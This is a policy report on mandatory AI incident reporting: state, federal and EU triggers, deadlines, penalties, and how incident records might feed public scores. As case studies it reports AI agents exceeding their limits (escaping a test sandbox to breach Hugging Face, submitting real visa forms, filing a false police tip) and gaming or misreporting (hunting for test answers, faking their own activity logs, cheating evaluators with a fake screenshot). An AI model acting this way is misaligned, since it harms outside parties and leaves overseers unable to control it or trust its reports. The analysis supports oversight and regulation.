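# Mandatory incident reporting for AI: what must be reported, how developers could be publicly scored, and what breach-disclosure laws teach

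## Incident reports, breach notices and public scores: the basic ideas

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong. In the United States, reports of aviation incidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of harmful drug reactions go to the Food and Drug Administration. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written similar duties for artificial intelligence, and members of Congress have introduced federal bills. The state laws bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

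Cybersecurity breach laws have put a comparable duty on companies for more than twenty years, so they offer evidence on the effects of forced disclosure. Another idea is to turn incident records into public scores, which would let customers and legislators compare developers. Private bodies already grade AI developers, but the AI laws don't provide for such grades.

### The terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, describes a well-known example from July 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, produced antisemitic language and praised Hitler when users prompted it, shortly after an update had relaxed its safety filters.

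A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose an AI agent that manages a clinic's files sends a command to delete the patient records, and the command fails only because the server is offline. The clinic has lost nothing, but it has the same fault to fix as if the records had been deleted. Definitions differ on whether such an event counts as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues compared the main ones in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) and found that most policy definitions, including the EU's, require actual harm, while some public databases also include events that nearly caused harm.

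No authority could read a report of every odd chatbot answer, so each law sets a trigger, the conditions that make an event reportable. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a report when an AI system causes a death. The three state laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The term mainly covers death, bodily injury or catastrophe, with one further category for models that deceive their own developers. Grok's outburst made headlines around the world, but it would almost certainly have fallen outside all three state laws.

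The reporting clock is the time allowed for a report and the moment that time starts. New York allows 72 hours, and the clock can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If a model injures someone on a Monday and the developer's staff piece together what happened on Friday morning, the report is due the following Monday morning.

A confidential report goes to a government body, which does not make it public. In Illinois, for instance, nobody can obtain a developer's incident report through a freedom-of-information request. A public disclosure gives the information to people outside government too. xAI made one when it issued a statement acknowledging how serious the Grok episode was.

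A public score is a published grade, rate or rank that lets outsiders compare named developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, rates AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average company scored 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well despite having many incidents.

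### Learning from failures and answering for them

An incident report can be used for learning, by showing how a failure happened so that the same company and others can prevent the next one. It can also be used for accountability, by establishing who was responsible so that a regulator, a court or a customer can act. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of AI incident reports as an open problem, which matters in practice because the purpose determines what a report should contain. An engineer who wants to learn from a failure needs the activity logs, the system's permissions and the staff's frank guesses about what they overlooked, but hardly needs the company's name. An official who wants to hold someone to account needs that name first, then the date, the harm and the rule the company broke.

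These needs can conflict. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, the best-known public catalogue of AI failures. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) points out that a company that records its AI incidents is documenting harm, which a plaintiff has to show in a lawsuit for damages. The plaintiff can demand the company's internal documents. The detailed, honest explanations that would most help safety are therefore also the most legally dangerous to keep, so the companies best placed to explain AI failures have the strongest reason not to write the explanations down. McGregor adds that the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome.

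McGregor bases this argument on incentives and on eight years of trying to get companies to share. He offers no count of incidents that companies chose not to record, and says that many do collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes under a safer name. So companies probably still learn from their own incidents, but they don't learn from each other's. McGregor's advice that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability would improve that company's products but do little for anyone else's.

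Other industries have eased the conflict by keeping the functions apart. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how pilots and other aviation staff can send confidential safety reports to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, tries something similar by barring the use of a developer's report as evidence against that developer in court. A plaintiff could still win by proving the same facts with other evidence.

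Accountability can discourage reporting, but some is necessary because a company that faces no penalty can simply stay silent. The Illinois law allows a fine of up to $1 million the first time a large developer fails to report. The fine is for the failure to report, and other laws deal with the incident itself. A public score would also hold developers accountable, but its effect on reporting is harder to judge. If it simply counted reported incidents, every honest report would hurt the developer's score.

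### Why voluntary records fall short

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from two collections that depend on the press. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, takes submissions based on journalism and academic work, and human editors check each against a set standard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to identify incidents in news stories in many languages.

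According to Stanford HAI, the database counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD monitor counted 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over half a year, about as many in a month as the database counts in a year. Both series climb steeply, but a tenfold gap between two counts of supposedly the same thing suggests that the totals depend heavily on how incidents are found.

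These figures count what somebody published. The database leans towards English-language media and high-profile cases, and its editors work slowly. The rise in its count could reflect more failures, more people using AI, more journalists covering it or more volunteers sending in links, and the figures don't separate these causes. In a survey that Stanford HAI conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Neither the survey nor any of the databases measures how often AI systems fail per million uses, which one would want to know before comparing two developers.

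The larger gap is in events that journalists never hear about. A victim of deepfake fraud may complain, but when a model under development deceives the staff who monitor it, there may be no victim, and the only witnesses work for the developer. Near misses are just as unlikely to become public. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

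Voluntary reporting has not filled the gap. McGregor hoped that corporations and governments would build a network of shared incident records around the database, but concedes that the network has not developed as hoped. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reviewed reporting systems in several sectors and found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommended mandatory reporting, supplemented by voluntary reports and reports from the public.

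A legal duty does not guarantee complete records either. A report by Bommasani and colleagues, which California's governor requested before the state legislated, cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. The argument for a mandate is that it covers events only the developer can see, but developers may not report all of them.

### The AI laws and bills

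Nine instruments come up repeatedly in this subject. Five are laws or official codes already adopted, and the other four are bills in the US Congress. Because a bill's status can change, the entry for each bill gives its last known step and the date.

- **California SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
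- **Illinois SB 315**, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, with its audit duty following a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.
- **The EU AI Act** became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of those models, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*
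- **The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice**, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models.
- **H.R. 9477**, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require designated developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Its sponsor introduced it on 25 June 2026, and it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to the bill-tracking page LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).
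- **H.R. 9925**, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal oversight of frontier AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties, who introduced it on 23 July 2026; in September it was still before two House committees.
- **H.R. 9333**, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 and sent it to the full House.
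- **S. 5061**, the Secure AI Development Act, aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, shows its introduction in the Senate on 21 July 2026 and, as of August, nothing further.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and sees a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The incident-reporting rules partly support both views. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words, but California gives developers 15 days to report one, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

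### Breach notices, and where a score could come from

A breach-disclosure law requires an organisation to tell regulators, affected people or investors about a cybersecurity breach. The familiar result is a letter telling customers that a thief may have their account details. Bommasani and colleagues note that California's law, the first of its kind, has applied since 2003 and that legislators have widened it several times as new threats appeared. Later rules added other audiences. A 2022 federal act provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency, and since 2023 the securities regulator has required listed companies to tell investors about serious incidents. Many breach notices reach the public, and researchers have been able to study their effects, whereas a critical safety incident report under the AI laws normally goes only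 to a government office.

That difference limits what anyone can score. A public score can be based on mandatory reports, with an agency publishing, say, how many incidents each named developer reported and how promptly. It can also be based on whatever is already public, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index is. The New York and Illinois laws leave little room for the first kind, because both keep the reports confidential and provide only for a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incident data, starting in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. In Illinois, outsiders will also be able to use the yearly independent audits that large developers must publish in redacted form. Each audit must state whether the company substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, but it does not have to cover the incident-reporting duty, which is in a different section.

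## Which events must be reported

An agency can publish figures only on events that developers must report to it, so the reporting trigger limits any score built on those reports. The triggers now in force or under discussion vary widely. California's covers almost nothing short of physical injury, whereas H.R. 9477 would require developers to report a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. Two events from 2026 show how much the wording matters.

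### The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped the test environment, reached Hugging Face and looked for the answers to the test.

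OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), describes the damage. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials to the company's messaging platform. Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it quarantined the model mainly responsible (an internal research prototype) and delayed its most advanced training runs. No physical injuries were reported.

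The other event did far less damage. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It did this once in May and 19 times in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department received 20 incomplete visa applications and processed none of them, and an official said its systems were never hacked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the agencies and calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal.

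### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use practically the same list:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
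4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Stolen weights or a loss of control must be reported once one person is injured. The threshold for the catastrophe category is much higher. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack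 or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

So if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would owe no incident report under these laws until somebody got hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported that California legislators narrowed their bill so that companies must report hacking only when it causes physical harm, and that New York's bill at the time also covered hacking that could cause serious harm. New York's final law has California's wording.

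Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but the three states' laws share wording, so they would apply to the Hugging Face breach in much the same way. Three of the four categories don't apply because the breach involved no injury or catastrophe. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are both types of conduct covered by the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was too small to meet that definition.

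The remaining category is the one for deceptive models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each element of this category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and find doubt about every one.

They begin with deception. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. That looks deceptive, but perhaps they were just using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, investigators at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Developers use such logs to monitor their agents, so it is now hard to argue that no deception took place. A lawyer might still ask whether the agents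 meant to mislead OpenAI's monitors or only the program grading the test.

The breach began in an evaluation, but the exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. OpenAI wanted to see the models hack a practice target in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, it had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they consider the setting element arguably met. OpenAI's later account supports their view, because agents had already started leaving each other messages and reaching the internet during training runs in May.

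Arnold and Llerena think that materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of fifty casualties. It did show that the models were dangerously good at hacking, but most improvements in AI raise the potential for harm, and the element would exclude very little if any such improvement were enough. But OpenAI itself described the breach in August as a "warning shot" for the world, showing that capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. After writing this, the company can't easily claim that the event revealed nothing about catastrophic risk, though a developer acting in good faith could still decide either way.

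The category requires all three elements, so moderate doubt about each one can make a reporting duty unlikely. A lawyer who thought each element 70% likely to be met, and treated the three as independent, would put the chance of a reporting duty at about 34%.

California's officials decided that the breach did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives such reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its findings on the faked logs sixteen days later.

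The visa applications fail the state test more clearly. They injured nobody and had nothing to do with catastrophe. The state laws count only deception of the model's own developer, so what the White House called fraud does not qualify, because it misled the State Department.

Other incidents have also fallen outside the law. Anthropic has reported that Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Mission Local notes that California's law did not cover the incidents Anthropic and Meta disclosed. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) concludes that the United States has no broad legal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

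### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

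The word "indirectly" makes this generous about causes, and there is no need to prove deception, but a near miss does not count.

The Hugging Face breach is a borderline case. It killed nobody, and Hugging Face contained it before it could do anything like irreversible damage to infrastructure. It might still qualify if the agents took personal information about Europeans, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But the Act exempts testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, and lawyers could argue about whether that exemption still applies when a prototype attacks an outside company.

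The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks in which a model was involved, among the incidents to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. This doesn't prove that the Act required notification, since a company may also notify as a precaution. The visa applications caused none of the listed harms and involved no break-in, so neither the Act nor the code would require a report.

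### The seven reportable activities in H.R. 9477

H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on AI incident reporting, has a much longer list. Its sponsor described it as a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. A developer would have to report when it knows or reasonably believes that any of these has occurred:

- **(A) Resisting control:** behaviour expressing that a model is attempting to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown, obtain unauthorised access or otherwise undermine human control.
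- **(B) Loss of weights:** unauthorised access to weights, their theft, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or signs that a model is trying to copy weights out by itself.
- **(C) Cyber capabilities:** abilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.
- **(D) AI research capabilities:** evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI, where the developer has reason to believe that the implications could be serious.
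- **(E) Weapons capabilities:** abilities that could materially help people to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons when they could not otherwise do so, again at a level that could pose serious risks.
- **(F) Near misses:** cases in which something from (A) to (E) was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck prevented it.
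- **(G) Additions:** anything else relating to serious harm to national security or public safety that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation.

Items (C), (D) and (E) are not incidents in the ordinary sense. A developer that discovered in testing that its new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would have to report it, even if nobody outside the company had used the model. The state laws would not require an incident report for the same discovery.

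The bill's near-miss clause is narrower than the usual meaning of "near miss". It applies only when harm did not occur for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such reasons are a third party's conduct and a user's lack of ability or intent. If a model gave a student accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, and no attack followed because the student was only curious, the developer would have to report it. The clause would not apply if the developer's filter had blocked the answer.

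This keeps the number of reports down but loses some useful information. If two safeguards fail and a third catches the problem, engineers elsewhere would want to know about the two failures. The clause would not require the developer to report them, although item (A) might if the model had been trying to get around the safeguards.

The Hugging Face breach clearly fits item (A), since the agents circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised access. It probably fits (C) as well. The bill exempts testing, but only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in deployment. Doubt about any one of these conditions therefore favours reporting under H.R. 9477. The state laws work the other way. In California, doubt about any one element of the deception category can excuse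 the developer from reporting. However, the bill would apply only to models that the Secretary of Commerce had designated, so its effect on an unreleased prototype would depend on regulations that do not yet exist.

It's less clear whether the bill would require the visa applications to be reported. The model acted outside its practice environment, but item (A) refers to a model "attempting" to evade, deceive or gain access. A model that used a public form because the practice copy wouldn't load may not have been attempting any of these. Much would depend on whether its recorded reasoning showed that it recognised the form as real. The near-miss clause wouldn't apply, because twenty incomplete forms posed no serious risk to public safety.

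### Control incidents and control near misses

The visa applications led the federal government to demand reports before it had defined what to report. On 9 October 2026, the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose "incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". As Curi and colleagues note, the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report. It also didn't define an incident, so in principle it covers both the Hugging Face breach and a chatbot's wrong answer about train times.

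A week later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined an SI control incident. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for advanced AI. The practices are voluntary and come from NIST, NSA and CISA, which deal with technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity respectively. An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. An incident counts whether it happens during development, evaluation or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

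"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent as instructed and look for the primary cause elsewhere. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a robot arm without permission has caused a control incident, even if it did not hack anything.

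A control near miss is an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one. Unlike H.R. 9477, the guidance counts near misses that the developer's own safeguards stopped.

The Hugging Face breach is a clear example of a control incident. OpenAI had instructed its agents to find security flaws, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. The agents also took direction from each other, which complicates the classification. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent told it to go ahead. Since the definition covers actions by "one or more" agents, it is sensible to treat the group as a whole and ask whether any person directed it.

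The visa applications also seem to fit. Hoefer points out that nobody had hacked the model and that this was not a conventional intrusion. The model had crossed from a practice environment into a live government process without being told to, which looks much like a control incident. The agencies don't require any outside impact, so Anthropic would have a weak argument if it said that actions with minimal impact were not "significant". The agencies do, however, allow severity to vary with the degree of impact. If the model had filled in the live form and stopped before submitting it, the event would have been at least a near miss.

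A law that simply adopted the agencies' definition would also have a gap, because it would miss deliberate misuse. If a terrorist persuades a model to help design a weapon, the model has done what a person told it to do, so no control incident has occurred. Yet this is one of the dangers that the state laws and H.R. 9477 try hardest to cover. The agencies' definition is broader than California's about harm but narrower about causes. NIST itself takes a broader view of incidents in its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

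### How wide should the trigger be?

The best evidence for a wider trigger is what happened at OpenAI before July. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. California's law almost certainly didn't require a report, because nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. Under H.R. 9477, or a mandatory version of the agencies' definition, OpenAI would probably have had something to report about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of the messages. A duty to report might have led somebody to work it out, but the government might have understood the report no better than OpenAI did.

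Arnold and Llerena, who write for the legal think tank LawAI, argue that the state laws expect developers to know too much before they report. A developer must first establish whether its model engaged in deception and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, which are questions that the report and its follow-up should help to answer. They also point out that if developers report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it would not have learned anyway, because a disaster with fifty casualties would be in the news long before the report arrived.

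The proposal would make an event reportable when it is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Such events might include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a reportable event would no longer have to involve either. The theft of a model would be reportable even if nobody was injured. Since events that surprise people today may be routine in two years, the proposal would let a regulator revise the list.

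GovAI also recommends covering more events, including near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents broke into and developers' own announcements. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, GovAI takes this as a sign that those laws have important gaps.

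Hoefer's argument for reporting near misses is that they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. With enough reports, an agency could see which safeguards keep catching problems and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm. No AI regulator has yet shown that it can do this.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for a narrow trigger. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Thierer warned that sweeping requirements for a proposed national incident database would burden companies and lead to unnecessary data collection. Thierer said disclosure mandates can backfire and produce information that isn't "all that useful", and preferred to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. These remarks date from December 2025, seven months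 before the Hugging Face breach. They also support the state laws less than they first appear to, because a trigger based on specific capabilities could look more like items (C) to (E) of H.R. 9477 than like California's list of injuries.

California's Office of Emergency Services has defended the state's law on similar grounds, telling Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable when a criminal steals a developer's payroll files, but less so for an attack that the developer's own models carried out. OpenAI's leaders opposed a stricter California bill in 2024 but have since called for strengthening the current law.

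A wide trigger could also swamp the people who read the reports, as the wording of H.R. 9477 shows. Items (C) to (F) all refer to serious risks or implications, but item (A) has no such threshold and covers any behaviour expressing an attempt to deceive evaluators. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app submitted a screenshot of a fake version instead. The bill's exemption probably wouldn't apply to this attempt to deceive an evaluator, because the task tested programming rather than honesty. Read literally, the bill could require developers to report every such episode they knew about, and the Secretary of Commerce would then have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each one.

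Supporters of wider reporting have two main answers. One is to make most reports easy to file. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could combine minor events into periodic, anonymised reports, and that lawmakers could reserve more demanding disclosures for today's narrow categories. The other is to make only some reporting compulsory. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit behind the database proposal, told Bloomberg Government that reporting should be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. The weakness of this plan is that reporting the Hugging Face breach might well have been voluntary.

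Hugging Face, an outside victim with its own security team, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced the attack to its models. The breach became public within days without any mandate, so an opponent could say that a reporting duty wouldn't have mattered. But in late May there was no similar outside party to disclose what had happened. This difference supports a wider trigger than the states have, at least for cases in which agents get past the controls on them, whether or not anyone is hurt. It does not support a duty to report every attempt to cheat on a test.

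The line between the two is hard to draw because there is no agreed scale. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to create their own severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. If a law used the word "significant" before such a scale existed, each developer would have to decide for itself what the word meant, and a cautious company could file dozens of reports on behaviour that a competitor never reported.

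## Who must report, by when, and what the report contains

The table compares the reporting duties in three state laws, two bills in Congress and two European texts. The European texts are the voluntary Code of Practice and Article 73 of the AI Act. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

| Duty | Who must report | Deadline | Contents and follow-up | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
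|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short statement, whether internal use was involved; amended report optional | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
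| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | As in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from learning sufficient facts; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Law largely modelled on California's and New York's | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation |
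| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Developers, and companies that substantially modify models, if the Secretary of Commerce designates them | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; faster if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Description, discovery date, causes, security implications; supplemental reports compulsory | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation, each day separate |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Date, reason the event qualifies, whether internal use was involved, anything regulations add; amendments as necessary | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; in urgent cases, law enforcement | $1 million per violation, each day separate |
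| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Timeline, harm, chain of events, root cause, corrective action; updates every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | EU AI Office | None in the Code; under the Act, 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | Incomplete first report allowed; provider must investigate | National market surveillance authority | Set by member states |

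### When the clock starts

Amendments have changed the start date, reporting deadlines and maximum fines in New York's law. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) moved the start to 1 January 2027, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still showed that date in late October. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments kept the 72-hour deadline, added the 24-hour one, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million.

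The start date in Illinois is slightly less clear. A reader of Davis Wright Tremaine's summary could conclude that the reporting duty begins in 2028. But another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says that most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that only the framework and audit duties start later.

How a law defines the start of the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. California's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

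Suppose an engineer finds alarming logs on 1 March, and the company's lawyers decide on 20 March that the event was a critical safety incident. If the logs alone were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's deadline would be 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the critical safety incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April to report.

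New York's "or" also leaves some room for argument, since a company might say it can count from its formal determination. Illinois seems to have closed that gap. The law firm Clark Hill describes a single starting point there, when the developer learns sufficient facts, and the FRONTIER Act has the same one.

In Europe, the Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline is presumably shorter for a disruption such as a power cut than for a death because the authorities can still do something about the disruption.

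If Congress passes one of the bills, the state deadlines could change too. California and New York can each let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. On timing, H.R. 9477's seven-day deadline would meet that standard in California but probably not in New York. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would meet it in both states.

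### The Philadelphia tip

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders, falsely claiming that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

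The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No state law would have required a report, because the tip injured nobody. The episode is still a useful test of the deadlines, because all three dates are public. Hoefer observes that it involves at least three different time periods. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police.

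If the tip had been reportable and the clock had started on 28 September, nine days would have met California's deadline with almost a week to spare, but missed the deadline in H.R. 9477 by two days and New York's by six. Even the strictest of these rules would have shortened the 81-day delay by only six days, because the deadlines run from discovery and the longest delay came before that.

The reporting deadline currently runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that seldom reads its logs may rarely have to report. Counting from the incident would not work, since a company can't report what it doesn't know about. Lawmakers could count from the date when a reasonably careful company would have noticed, or set minimum standards for monitoring. They could also require every report to give the dates of the incident and its discovery, so that a regulator can see how long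 detection took.

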